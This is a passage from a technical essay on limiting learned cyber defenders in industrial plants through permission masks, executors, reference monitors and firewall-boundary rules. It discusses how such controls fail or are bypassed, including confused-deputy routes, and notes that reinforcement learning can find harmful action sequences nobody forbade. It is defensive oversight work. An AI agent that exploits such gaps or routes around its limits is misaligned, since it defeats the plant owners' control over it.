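In all four pairs, the check slowed early training and helped later. On the ship, by contrast, a mask sped up learning from the start. One possible explanation is that agents without the check received an immediate penalty for sending useless restorations. But the check also changes how the training program assigns rewards to decisions, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Four pairs are too few to be confident that the later advantage would always appear.

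Chance has a large effect on all these scores. When Rice and colleagues trained KEEP for longer with three different seeds, the final means were −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97. Two of the runs were still improving when they stopped, but the spread of about 127 points is more than twice the 52-point gap between the hand-written rule and the learned choice in the hierarchical defender. That gap may therefore be partly due to chance in training, although the same rule also scored higher against three other attackers.

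The simulator also discards orders from outside a defender's policy if they arrive while the defender is busy. Rice and colleagues added a scripted supervisor that had information on which machines were infected and ordered defenders to restore them. At first, the supervisor sent orders without checking whether a defender was busy. Against an especially destructive attacker, KEEP carried out 60.5% of the orders and the hierarchical defender only 35.8%. The simulator discarded nearly all the others without an error message. When the supervisor waited until each defender was idle, about 99% of its orders went through, and the scores improved by 172.7 and 316.3 points.

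A plant operator trying to overrule a learned defender could face the same problem. If the software silently drops the operator's command because the defender is still carrying out another action, the operator may believe that an infected workstation is offline.

### Defenders in 2026

Recent guidance still treats masks mainly as a way to remove invalid actions. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* contains advice from a November 2025 workshop on building training environments, held by 25 specialists from universities, companies and governments. It recommends basing masks on the condition of the network and on the agent's privileges. Masks based on privileges could also reflect what the agent is permitted to do, since an owner could withhold the privilege to change a safety controller. The guidance also recommends an interface that makes constraints on actions easy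 to add and remove, which would help someone test a prohibition.

Other researchers are working on how to change a defender's priorities after training. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, start with a trained defender that has no direct incentive to protect certain important servers. They build a second policy that favors actions protecting the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those servers, and mix the two:

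new probability = (1 − α) × trained policy's probability + α × second policy's probability

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much influence the second policy has. An adaptive version switches between the policies depending on the state of the network. In simulations with 16 to 61 machines, Mujtaba and colleagues found that this aligned the defender more closely with the chosen priorities while preserving its core performance. Changing the reward during training failed on the larger networks.

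Policy shaping is useful when priorities change during an attack, but it doesn't enforce a prohibition. If the trained policy gives a forbidden action a probability of 0.9, the second policy gives it 0, and α is 0.5, the mixed policy still gives it 0.45. The probability reaches zero only if α is 1 or the trained policy also gives the action 0. To rule the action out, an owner could apply a hard mask after the mixing.

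*Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) retrains defenders to handle unfamiliar attackers. The researchers give a simulated attacker two new abilities: flooding a service with traffic, and breaking into machines with a 10% chance of detection instead of 95%. The attacker learns to use these abilities through rewards for progress from a behavior tree, which breaks a goal into a hierarchy of smaller tasks. Defenders retrained against this attacker did better against the new attacks and remained effective against the old ones.

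The behavior tree in this work guides the attacker's training and does not limit the defender. Potteiger and colleagues also describe earlier systems in which a tree switches between defense policies when the attacker's behavior changes. That use is closer to the hand-written rule in CAGE 4, but those trees are meant to choose effective responses. A tree that forbids harmful responses would need different conditions.

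Both experiments ran in versions of the simulator from the second CAGE challenge. Learned defenders have mostly stayed in simulators and small test networks, and Rice and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that they knew of no defender in production whose responses came from reinforcement learning. Companies already automate some responses with playbooks, which can isolate or reinstall a machine without human approval.

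The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which also funded the ship research, supported an effort to move a defender from a simulator called PrimAITE to PalisAIDE, a system that runs on virtual machines and physical hardware. According to *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, the effort had some success but took a great deal of engineering. The workshop also warned that simulators can give an agent information that no real monitoring tool could supply, such as a list of infected machines. A mask that uses such information in training would not have it on a real network.

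## What would a permission mask modelled on zones look like?

A permission mask modelled on zones would be a short table. Each row is a group of devices where a wrong action would do about the same harm, and each column is a type of action a learned defender can take. The plant's owner marks the combinations the defender may use and forbids all others. A separate program checks every command against the table, because a mask inside the defender's own code is too easy to lose or bypass.

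Nobody appears to have built such a table for a learned defender in a working plant, but two recent designs contain many of the parts. Ghanem's design includes a catalog of approved actions for defenders in factories. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, adapt the rule that self-driving cars may operate only within approved conditions. Their version lists the assets, times, kinds of data and responses approved for an automated defender in a company's security center. They applied it to two scenarios on paper but didn't test it in a working center.

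The following template joins these parts to the zoning procedure of IEC 62443. It is a proposal, not an established method:

1. List every device the defender can act on and every action it can take.
2. Group the devices by the harm a wrong action could do.
3. Decide which types of action the defender may use on each group.
4. Deny everything else, including anything the plant adds later.
5. Choose where to enforce the table, with stronger enforcement where the harm is greater.
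6. Name a person who approves changes.
7. Record the result and test it.

### Listing and grouping

*Zoning and Conduits for Railways* (Klarer and Schlehuber, 2022), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, compares zoning to a 10,000-piece puzzle in which people have to turn over and sort the pieces before joining any. Some systems turn out to have no owner, and the guide suggests, perhaps half in jest, that shutting one down may bring an owner forward.

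Actions need to be defined as carefully as devices, because one name can cover several operations. Ghanem defines each action by the assets it touches, its benefit, its side effects, the approval it needs, its maximum duration, how to undo it and what to log. By this standard, 30 minutes of extra passive logging on a particular gateway counts as an action, but "block suspicious traffic" doesn't until someone specifies the protocol, endpoints, duration and approval.

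In the small plant that heats cleaning liquid, "contain" could mean switching off the network port that a device uses. "Recover" is harder to define for a controller. It could mean restarting the controller with its existing program or loading a fresh copy. The defender can't load anything onto the tank controller unless someone goes to the cabinet and turns the key switch.

A zone's protection depends on the harm an attacker could do through its devices, whereas a permission mask has to group devices by the harm the defender could do by mistake. The same device can therefore be strict in one and lenient in the other. The engineering workstation needs a strict boundary because malware there could rewrite the heater's program. But if the defender disconnects it unnecessarily, staff only lose the ability to reprogram controllers for a few hours, so it belongs in a lenient row of the table.

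As in the initial risk assessment of IEC 62443, the assessors can ignore likelihood. They ask what would happen if the defender took the action at the worst possible moment. Disconnecting one operator screen is tolerable as long as the other works, but disconnecting a tank controller while the heater is on is unacceptable.

### A table for 12 devices

Suppose the plant has added a second production line and now has 12 devices:

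- Two safety devices: a temperature cutout for each tank.
- Four control devices: a tank controller and a pump controller for each line.
- Six operations devices: two operator screens, the engineering workstation, the historian, a backup server and a remote-access gateway.

The defender can contain, eradicate or recover each device, or it can wait. This gives 12 × 3 + 1 = 37 actions. The owner forbids all actions on safety devices, allows only "recover" on control devices, and allows everything on operations devices:

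| Group | Devices | Contain | Eradicate | Recover | Actions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 2 | − | − | − | 0 of 6 |
| Control | 4 | − | − | + | 4 of 12 |
| Operations | 6 | + | + | + | 18 of 18 |
| Wait (no device) | | | | | 1 of 1 |
| Total | 12 | | | | 23 of 37 |

The layout resembles the "communication matrix" that Klarer and Schlehuber recommend, in which a railway marks traffic between zones as allowed, read-only or prohibited and derives its firewall rules from the marks. Because devices are grouped, the owner here makes only nine decisions, one for each group and action type, and would still make nine with 500 devices. If someone forgets to assign a new device to a group, the defender can't act on it. A new type of action, such as resetting a password, stays forbidden until the owner adds a column for it.

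The table removes 14 actions, or 38% of the total, but they don't all matter equally. Losing the six actions on the cutouts does little harm, because a defender that interferes with a cutout could disable the last safeguard. Losing the eight on the controllers is more serious. Suppose malware spreads from the engineering workstation to a pump controller and then tries to reach a tank controller. The defender can contain and clean the workstation, which stops new infections from that machine, and it can restart any controller the malware knocks offline. But it can't cut off the infected pump controller or remove the malware from it, so a person has to do that.

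A developer could estimate this loss by training one defender with all 37 actions and another with the 23, then running both against the same attacks. The comparison would be fair only if the simulator also modelled the liquid in the tanks. Otherwise the defender with 37 actions could disconnect controllers without penalty, and would look better than it is.

The permission mask also has to work alongside a validity mask. If both are lists of ones and zeros, a program can multiply them entry by entry:

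final mask = permission mask × validity mask

An action remains available only if both masks have a 1 for it, so combining them can have unexpected effects. On the simulated ship, Wilson and colleagues block "recover" on any infectable device that the defender hasn't contained. If the plant's developers copied that rule for controllers, the defender could never make "recover" available on its own, because under the table's rules it can't contain a controller. The four "recover" actions would be unusable, leaving the defender with at most 19 usable actions. The ship's rule for critical devices, which allows "recover" whenever the device is offline, would suit the controllers better.

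### Four places to enforce it

The owner can enforce the table in the policy's code, in the software that carries out the defender's actions (the executor), in the network, or in the target device. They differ most in what happens when something else goes wrong:

| Enforcement point | The policy chooses badly | An attacker controls the policy's program | The mask is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's code | Limit holds | Limit fails | Limit fails |
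| Executor | Limit holds | Holds if the executor runs separately and only it can log in to the devices | Holds if the executor has its own copy of the table |
| Network | Holds for messages the firewall can tell apart | Holds if the attacker can't change the firewall's rules | Limit holds |
| Target device | Holds for commands the device can refuse | Holds unless the attacker has a login the device accepts for them | Limit holds |

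The mask on the simulated ship is an example of the first row. At each step, a program uses conditions from a configuration file to work out which actions to allow, and sends the list to the policy along with the alerts. A badly trained neural network can't get around the mask because it only produces scores. But an attacker who takes over the program could edit the configuration file, skip the masking step, or ignore the neural network and send commands under the defender's name. If the list is missing and the code fills the gap with ones, all 37 actions become available to a policy that has learned to depend on its mask.

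An executor receives the chosen action and either carries it out or blocks it, much like the shield in Ghanem's simulated factory. It can block all 14 forbidden actions because it receives both the device name and the action. It needs to run under its own account, preferably on its own machine, and keep the device passwords where the policy's program can't read them.

A firewall can check only the commands that pass through it, and a device only those sent to it. According to the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), the place of enforcement determines which operations a check can cover and which effects it can block. For example, the defender contains a pump controller by telling a network switch to turn off a port. That command never passes the firewall in front of the controller, and the controller's key switch has no effect on it. The owner would therefore have to restrict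 the defender's account on the network switch to the ports of the six operations devices. That account must not have full administrator rights, or the defender could remove the limits, much as the intruder at the Polish wind farms gained control of the firewalls that separated the subnets.

The key switch is crude in another way, because it blocks every new program, whether it comes from malware or a legitimate repair. But it still works even if an attacker controls every computer in the plant.

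Stronger enforcement takes more effort, so it makes sense to reserve it for the rows where harm would be greatest. For the controllers, the owner could combine a mask, an executor and a restricted account on the network switch. For the cutouts, the defender should have no login, no conduit and no control over their network ports. No actions in the table are forbidden on the operations devices, so the executor only has to confirm that a command really refers to one of them.

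Because this table is the same in every state, developers could instead build a policy with only 23 outputs and no permission mask. The neural network would have no outputs for forbidden actions, so a missing mask couldn't make them available. But if the owner wanted to permit a new action, the developers would have to change the network and retrain it. An attacker who controlled the program could still send any command, so the plant would need the executor either way.

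### A test from 1972

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes a test of whether a check like this is trustworthy. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and Anderson's panel assumed that one of them was malicious and already had a legitimate account. The panel proposed a "reference monitor" that compares every attempt to use a file, program or device with a list of what that user may do. It illustrated the list with a matrix of users and resources, much like the plant's table.

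A mechanism that implements a reference monitor has to meet three requirements:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it, with no way around.
- It is small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

The report applied the test to a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system for tasks such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the hardware didn't check every access. Treating the operating system as the monitor didn't help, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too large to verify, and testers had broken into it several times.

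A mask inside the policy's code fails for similar reasons. The program applies it only to choices that the neural network makes, so a maintenance script that uses the defender's account bypasses it. It isn't tamper-resistant, since it shares memory and permissions with the program it is supposed to limit. Even if the masking step is only a few lines long, a reviewer would have to verify the whole program, including the machine learning library, because a fault anywhere in it could overwrite the mask. The mask is still worth having because it lets the defender learn to work within the limits, but it can't be the only thing that enforces them.

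An executor has a better chance of meeting the requirements. With a static table, it looks up a device and an action and returns yes or no, and a tester can try all 37 commands in an afternoon. Whether it meets the other requirements depends on the rest of the plant. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which examines agents built on language models, concludes that a monitor must be outside the model and must also check every path. Under Anderson's rule for exceptions, if the system suspends the check for a program, that program becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standards. In the plant, this would apply to a supplier's remote-support tool if the defender could start it.

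*Agenra* (2026) describes a monitor that checks the actions of AI agents with a small compiled core whose functions have machine-checked proofs. The paper notes that a monitor can't enforce a rule that is missing from its policy. Similarly, even a perfectly verified executor would let the defender contain a cutout if someone had entered the cutout in the operations row by mistake.

### Who approves and tests it

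The table therefore needs an owner who understands the plant. The person responsible for production and safety is a better choice than the team that trains the defender, because that team usually wants the defender to have more actions and score higher. Klarer and Schlehuber record an accountable organization for every zone and conduit. For each class of action, Ghanem specifies who carries it out, who answers for it, whom they consult and whom they inform. For the most serious changes, the owner could require a second signature, as Kang and colleagues do before a defender acts on customer-facing systems or important user accounts.

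The record should give the reason for each mark in the table. Five years from now, someone who finds a minus sign under "contain" for a pump controller should be able to learn that it protects a pump from running dry, and check whether that pump still exists. Staff also need a copy they can read when the network is down, because that is when they are most likely to want it.

Three tests would cover most of the template:

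1. Send all 37 commands to the executor on a test network and check that it accepts 23 and refuses 14.
2. Repeat this with the policy's mask removed. The results should be the same.
3. Log in to the defender's server and try to reach the controllers, the cutouts and the network switches without going through the executor. Every attempt should fail.

The executor also needs to log each command it accepts or refuses. Kang and colleagues want these logs kept in a store the agent can't rewrite, and recommend a one-way link to it for high-impact defenders. Their log includes the versions of the model and its rules, so an investigator can tell which version of the table was in force.

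### When the defender stops

Unlike a firewall, which still keeps attackers out when it fails closed, a defender that fails closed stops defending, so an attacker who is already inside can carry on. There may be little time to respond. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in a test by the consulting firm Booz Allen in an isolated lab, AI models went from a compromised perimeter to an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. According to *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), CISA warned in November 2026 that such tools use familiar techniques but let attackers work faster and against more targets.

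If every entry in the final mask is 0, the mask blocks nothing. The usual method replaces all 37 scores with the same large negative number, so softmax gives every action a probability of 1/37, and the defender has a 38% chance of choosing one of the 14 forbidden actions. The entry for "wait" should therefore always be 1, and the program should treat a mask of all zeros as an error.

If the mask is missing but the executor works, the defender is safe but possibly useless. If the policy gives a probability of 0.9 to containing a tank controller, for example, the executor refuses nine commands in ten, and the defender does almost nothing while the attack continues. This fault is easy to detect because the executor never has to refuse anything when its table and the mask agree. A single refusal should therefore raise an alarm. The software also has to tell the defender about the refusal. *Kairos*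 (2026), which proposes a monitor for language-model agents, requires this so that the agent doesn't continue as if its action had taken effect.

The template needs a default action for these cases. Ghanem suggests "hold posture," which changes nothing, or an increase in passive monitoring. Holding is safe only if the current state is safe. If the defender crashes just after disconnecting an operator screen, the screen stays disconnected. A time limit on each action would reconnect the screen, but it would also reconnect an infected workstation. The owner should probably set a separate limit for each device, with a short one for anything the operators need to see or control the process.

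A simple hand-written defender could then take over. The one on the simulated ship needs neither a neural network nor a mask. It did worse than the masked defender when alerts were least reliable, so it would be a stopgap. Its commands should go through the same executor, because hand-written rules can also be wrong.

The 14 forbidden actions remain available to people, and each one needs a procedure. To contain a tank controller, for example, an operator might first switch off the heater by hand and then unplug the network cable. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a design for an autonomous defender, similarly argues that no automated system can safely reset the main administrator password on an office network, because it cannot reliably list in advance all the places the reset will affect. The defender should recognize such a limit and give the operator enough context to finish the job. In the plant, "pump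 controller 2 is probably infected, and the workstation that infected it is offline" would be far more useful than a general alarm.

The person named must also be able to respond in time. Kang and colleagues measure human oversight as the probability that a qualified person can override the defender within a set time, which they estimate from response logs and on-call records. If staff respond within the limit in 17 of 20 drills, the estimate is 0.85, which fails their default test because it requires 95% of responses to arrive in time. They also want at least two independent ways to halt the agent. An operator whose only route to the controllers runs through the executor can't reach them if the executor crashes.

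Official advice on AI in industrial plants is consistent with this. Agencies from seven countries issued CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Its conclusion stresses human decisions, failsafe mechanisms and anomaly detection, according to SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*.

### Is the table worth the trouble?

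The table is useful mainly because people can check it. A process engineer can read the control row and object to it without knowing anything about neural networks. The table also doesn't depend on training, so developers can replace the policy with a better one and the executor will still enforce the same 14 prohibitions.

A written limit also helps investigators after a mistake. In one scenario from Kang and colleagues, an AI defender sees a server renaming files in bulk, mistakes this for ransomware and isolates the server, which takes down a service for customers. The renaming was part of an approved migration that the organization had never entered in the defender's limits, so investigators can trace the failure partly to that omission. The plant's table would not have prevented this error, because it has no entries for times or planned work. If staff reorganized the backup server, the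 defender could wrongly disconnect it, though the consequences would be minor.

The most obvious objection is the amount of work involved. Klarer and Schlehuber expect the zoning of a railway to take several rounds, followed by a new risk assessment whenever a threat changes and at least once a year. They also note that redundant control systems send duplicate messages, and that ordinary firewalls can misclassify the legitimate replies as a flooding attack and block them. A plant that already follows IEC 62443 has done much of this work, but it would still have to assess each type of action the defender can take.

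The rules can also be wrong. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that their mask adds bias, and they compare the drawbacks of masking with those of designing a reward by hand. An older set of experiments shows how uneven the effects can be. Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki (2020), in *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed actions from agents that were learning to play video games:

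| Game | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, four small tasks | Mask unavailable actions | Crucial in one task, a large help in another, no improvement in two |
| Obstacle Tower | Remove "move backward" | Faster learning |
| Six Atari games | Remove actions the game doesn't use | No clear difference on average |
| Doom | Remove movement buttons | Worse results in the harder scenarios |

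The Doom result is the most relevant to the plant, because the buttons did something useful. The experiments are old and none involved safety, but they support the general point that removing working actions is likely to reduce performance.

The hardest objection to answer is that a mask also blocks useful responses. *Kairos* argues that a monitor that can only allow or block actions must err towards refusing legitimate work or letting attacks through, because it often can't tell what an action is for. The plant's table errs towards refusal. Attackers have no such table, and research already shows a gap in autonomy. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that all the offensive AI systems it examined could carry out some actions on their own, compared with 85.7% of the defensive ones, which developers mostly limit to lower-risk tasks. Kang and colleagues allow pre-approved exceptions,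 such as isolating a production system when there are strong signs of ransomware. Such exceptions restore some of the lost responses, but the limit then depends on the defender's alerts being right.

Kanervisto and colleagues advise developers to start with only the necessary actions and add others back if the agent learns well. A plant could do the same under a stricter condition, adding an action only when its owner accepts the harm that action could do. Ghanem recommends starting in an advisory mode, in which the defender makes recommendations and the system records whether operators accept them. The plant could run a second policy in this mode, without a permission mask and with no connection to the executor. After a few months of exercises and real alerts, the owner would know how often the policy had recommended containing a controller and how often the operators had agreed.

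## How can permitted actions produce a forbidden effect?

An action mask limits the commands a defender can send, but it doesn't limit what other components do as a result. A defender that isn't allowed to touch a controller can still change the controller's behavior through a machine it is allowed to repair. It can also take actions that are harmless individually but harmful together, or move the boundary that should have contained the damage. Training can make these outcomes more likely because it reinforces whatever earns reward.

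### Direct permission and reach

An engineer can draw a plant's permissions as a graph, with a node for each component and an arrow from one component to another if the first may act on the second. A component's reach is every component it can get to by following one or more arrows. The graph's transitive closure is the set of all pairs (a, b) where b is within a's reach. If it contains (a, b) and (b, c), it also contains (a, c), even if no arrow runs directly from a to c.

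Suppose a cautious owner lets the defender act only on the historian in the small plant. The historian sends files to the engineering workstation, which writes settings to the tank controller. Four components make 12 ordered pairs. The owner has permitted three of them directly, but six are reachable:

| From | To the defender | To the historian | To the workstation | To the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
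| Defender | | Direct | In two steps | In three steps |
| Historian | No | | Direct | In two steps |
| Workstation | No | No | | Direct |
| Controller | No | No | No | |

Matrix multiplication gives the same count. If A is a table with a 1 for each arrow and a 0 everywhere else, A² is nonzero wherever a two-step route exists, and A³ is nonzero wherever a three-step route exists. Here A, A² and A³ have 3, 2 and 1 nonzero entries, for a total of six reachable pairs. The gap between direct and reachable pairs widens as the chain gets longer. A chain of n components has n − 1 pairs with direct permission and n(n − 1)/2 reachable pairs, so a chain of 12 devices has 11 direct pairs and 66 reachable ones.

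The defender can do harm through this chain even without an attacker. Suppose the historian sends the workstation a nightly file of corrections for the tank's temperature sensor, and the workstation loads them into the controller. After a false alert, the defender restores the historian from a backup made before a technician replaced the sensor last month, an action its mask permits. That night the historian sends the old corrections, and the controller reads the liquid as 15 °C cooler than it is, so the heater stays on too long. The controller's key switch doesn't help, because it blocks new programs, not changes to settings. The cutout has its own sensor, so it should still cut the power in time.

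A mask on the defender can remove the first arrow in this chain but none of the later ones. Segmentation can cut the later ones, though the owner would first have to put the historian and the workstation in different zones:

| What the owner removes | Reachable pairs left | Can malware on the historian still affect the controller? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | Yes |
| The defender's actions on the historian, with a mask | 3 | Yes |
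| The historian's link to the workstation, with a firewall | 2 | No |
| The workstation's link to the controller, with a firewall | 3 | No |

The mask also leaves the historian unprotected, and the last option stops engineers from changing settings from the workstation. Cutting the link between the historian and the workstation looks best here. An engineer would then check the corrections and enter them by hand.

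Reach can be an overestimate, because an arrow means only that some action could have an effect. Restarting the historian, for example, may change nothing on the workstation. But reach is too low if the drawing omits a link, such as the private mobile network at the Polish heat and power plant.

Some devices affect each other through the physical process instead of the network. If the defender restarts the pump controller at the wrong moment, hot liquid stays in the tank longer than the recipe allows. No message passes between controllers, so a firewall has nothing to block. Masking the restart action works better here.

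### Two actions over one link

Masks also have the advantage when a harmless action and a harmful one travel over the same conduit to the same device. Suppose the defender manages the historian through an encrypted remote-administration session. The defender can use the session to restart the historian's database, which takes a minute, or to restore the whole disk from a backup, which can bring back the old corrections. A firewall can't tell the two commands apart, because they go to the same address and port and the session is encrypted. A mask can allow the defender to restart the database but not to restore the disk.

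In the graph, this means labeling each arrow with the actions it carries. The firewall deletes a whole arrow for everyone who uses it. The mask deletes only one label for one agent, so malware that steals the defender's login could still restore the disk.

### The confused deputy

The historian has no right to change the controller, but the workstation does, and it uses that right on the historian's behalf when it loads the old corrections. A trusted component that acts this way is called a confused deputy. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes a lightly altered true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers.

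Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and entered it as the file for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

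Neither the compiler nor the operating system had broken a rule. Hardy attributes the loss to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer and its own license, with no way to distinguish them. He considers several fixes and finds a problem with each. Refusing to write to the billing file would leave other sensitive files in the directory exposed, and refusing to write anywhere in the directory would block users who had legitimate access to it. Tymshare added a way for programs to specify which authority they were using, then found that some programs needed more than two authorities. At one point the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors."

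Hardy prefers to solve this with capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each identify a file and grant access to it. The customer would have to give the compiler a token for the output file, and could not have supplied one for the billing file. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved that capabilities differ fundamentally from ordinary access control, and formally defined what it means for a system to be free from confused deputy attacks.

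Capabilities would only partly solve the plant's problem. If the historian had to supply its own token for the controller, it could no longer change arbitrary settings through the workstation. But the nightly update needs a token for the sensor corrections, and that token would also let the outdated corrections through.

A learned defender can become a confused deputy. Malware on the historian isn't allowed to disconnect an operator screen, but the defender is. If the malware sends traffic that makes the screen look infected, the defender may disconnect the screen. Neither a mask that lets the defender disconnect operator screens nor a capability would prevent this, because the defender has the authority to disconnect the screen and is acting on false evidence.

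### Defenders that can change the boundary

So far the graph has stayed fixed. In CAGE Challenge 4, the competition with a segmented military network, defenders can change the graph by blocking traffic between two zones or allowing it again, each in a single step. *Control Traffic Between Zones*, a CAGE Challenge tutorial for competitors, calls blocking risky because it can lose the defenders points. It adds that a phishing email can still, in rare cases, let the attacker into an isolated zone.

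The rules in TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* include tables of which zones should be able to communicate in each phase of the mission. If headquarters counts as one zone, the tables cover seven networks, including the internet, and therefore 21 pairs. The reach figures below, calculated from those tables, assume that the attacker can take over a machine in any zone it enters:

| Phase | Pairs with a direct link | Reachable pairs |
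|---|---|---|
| Planning | 12 | 21 |
| Mission A | 8 | 15 |
| Mission A, with one link reopened between restricted zone A and operational zone A | 9 | 21 |
| Mission B | 8 | 15 |

During planning, the policy gives the contractor network, where the attacker starts, no direct link to operational zone A, but the attacker can still reach it in two steps through restricted zone A. Mission A isolates the operational zone completely, which removes six pairs. A single "allow" action between the two zones restores all six.

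The defenders observe both the intended policy and the actual state of the firewalls. But the listed penalties are for users who can't work, users who access compromised services, and the attacker's successes, not for a firewall that departs from the policy. A defender therefore has a reason to follow the policy only as far as doing so affects those penalties.

Trained defenders have used this power heavily. King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, represent the network as a graph and treat blocking and allowing as deleting and creating edges. They trained five defenders separately, one for each position in the challenge. Four concentrated on firewall rules, while the fifth, which had the largest area to defend, more often analyzed machines. Their team finished fifth, ahead of every other entry that wasn't based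 on hand-written rules.

### Can anyone tell in advance whether a right will leak?

A computer can quickly calculate reach in a fixed graph. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that the problem becomes much harder when the permitted actions include changing permissions.

Their model is a matrix with a row for each subject, such as a program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, carries out a few simple operations, each of which adds or deletes a right or creates or destroys a subject or object. A right leaks if some sequence of commands can add it to a cell that didn't have it. No algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether a given right can leak.

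The proof uses permissions to build a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape.

1. Each square of the tape is a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the squares in order.
2. A symbol on a square is a right that the subject holds over itself. The machine's internal state is another such right, held by the subject at the machine's current position.
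3. Each command makes one move of the machine by deleting and entering a few rights. If the machine runs out of tape, the command creates a new subject.
4. The right that represents the machine's final state leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state.

No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine will reach its final state, so none can decide whether an arbitrary right will leak. Harrison and colleagues also showed that the question can be undecidable even for a single, fixed set of commands.

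This doesn't mean that every system is beyond analysis. Someone can still prove that a particular plant's rules are safe, and several restrictions make a general method possible:

| Restriction | Can an algorithm decide whether a right can leak? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Each command performs only one operation | Yes, but the general problem is NP-complete, so the time needed probably grows exponentially |
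| No command creates subjects or objects | Yes, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, which is probably harder still |
| The specific system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in 1976 | Yes, in time proportional to the system's size |

The last result comes from *Foundational Results*, a chapter in a computer security textbook. Harrison and colleagues considered one-operation commands too limited to describe interesting systems.

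A plant with a fixed list of devices is in the third row. If a defender controls 21 links that can each be open or blocked, there are 2²¹ configurations, or about 2.1 million, and an ordinary computer can check what is reachable in each one. If the defender controls all 132 ordered pairs of 12 devices, there are about 5 × 10³⁹ configurations, too many to check one by one. If the defender can create accounts or virtual machines and give them rights, the problem is closer to the general case. Real machines can hold only a limited number of accounts, so the question is decidable in principle, but Harrison and colleagues point out that such limits don't make it easy.

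Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors in Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's paper, though neither affects its main result. One is the assumption, in the proof for one-operation commands, that deleting rights can never matter. Under the paper's formal definition, a right leaks if a command enters it in a cell that lacked it immediately beforehand, so deleting a right and then restoring it counts as a leak. Tripunitara and Li think Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman probably meant to ask whether a right can appear in a cell that lacked it at the start, which is also undecidable.

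The distinction matters for a defender that can block and allow traffic. If it blocks an approved link and later reopens it, the reopening is a leak under the original definition but not under the revised one. The revised definition is closer to what a plant owner would want to know. Opening an unapproved link is a leak under both, even if the defender closes it a minute later. Harrison and colleagues illustrate this with a command that gives a program the right to read a file and immediately removes that right. The matrix is the same afterwards, but the program may have copied the data in between. Malware could likewise cross a link during the minute it is open.

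### Letting a defender only tighten

One way to avoid the undecidability is to let the defender remove links but never add any. Every later graph is then part of the one the owner approved, so the defender's changes can't give anyone a new route, and checking the original graph once is enough.

The guarantee holds only if nobody else adds links. An engineer with administrator rights could add one at any time, so a strict test would find almost every plant unsafe. Harrison and colleagues suggest excluding from the test any subjects the owner trusts not to pass on a right. An owner might reasonably exclude the engineer, but should keep the learned defender in the test.

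Tightening restrictions can also cut off an essential function. After one false alert, the defender might block the link that lets operators see the tank's temperature. A defender that can only tighten restrictions can't undo this mistake, so wrongly blocked links would accumulate until someone else reopened them. Staff who can't do their jobs might also bypass the block, for instance by connecting a laptop through a phone, which would create a connection missing from the network diagram.

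A better arrangement would use two lists. One contains the links that the defender may never block, and the other contains all the links the owner has approved:

required links ⊆ current links ⊆ approved links

The defender can block and reopen any approved link that isn't required. The current links are always a subset of the approved ones, so reach can't exceed what the owner has checked, and the required links keep the operators' view open. The "allow" action in CAGE 4 already works partly this way, since it looks for an existing block between two zones and removes it, according to CAGE Challenge's *AllowTrafficZone*. A plant would also need to record who set each block, because a defender shouldn't reopen a link that an engineer has closed. The approved list would have to change with the plant's situation, as it does between missions in the challenge.

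Finer controls can make tighter restrictions less disruptive. In *Zero Trust-Enabled Adaptive Incident Response using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Godin and colleagues (2026) trained defenders on a simulated office network with 15 machines. A two-level defender with only conventional actions relied mainly on disconnecting machines. It stopped more attacks than a simpler learned defender but caused more than twice the disruption. The researchers then added three narrower actions: asking a user to authenticate again, withdrawing a machine's outbound access, and restricting its incoming connections. With these, disruption fell to 28% of the previous level and fewer attacks succeeded.

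The size of that reduction depends partly on disruption scores that the researchers assumed. The simulator doesn't model users' ordinary traffic, so they gave each action a score in advance, high for disconnecting a machine and low for restricting its connections. Security staff found these scores reasonable. In CAGE 4, where the simulator does model users' work, the defender with the narrower actions again stopped attacks better than the one without them, and it caused about as little disruption.

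### What training adds

A pump controller behind a firewall runs its program and doesn't look for another route past the firewall unless someone directs it to, for example by infecting it with malware. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, searches for sequences of actions that earn reward, whether the designer had them in mind or merely didn't forbid them.

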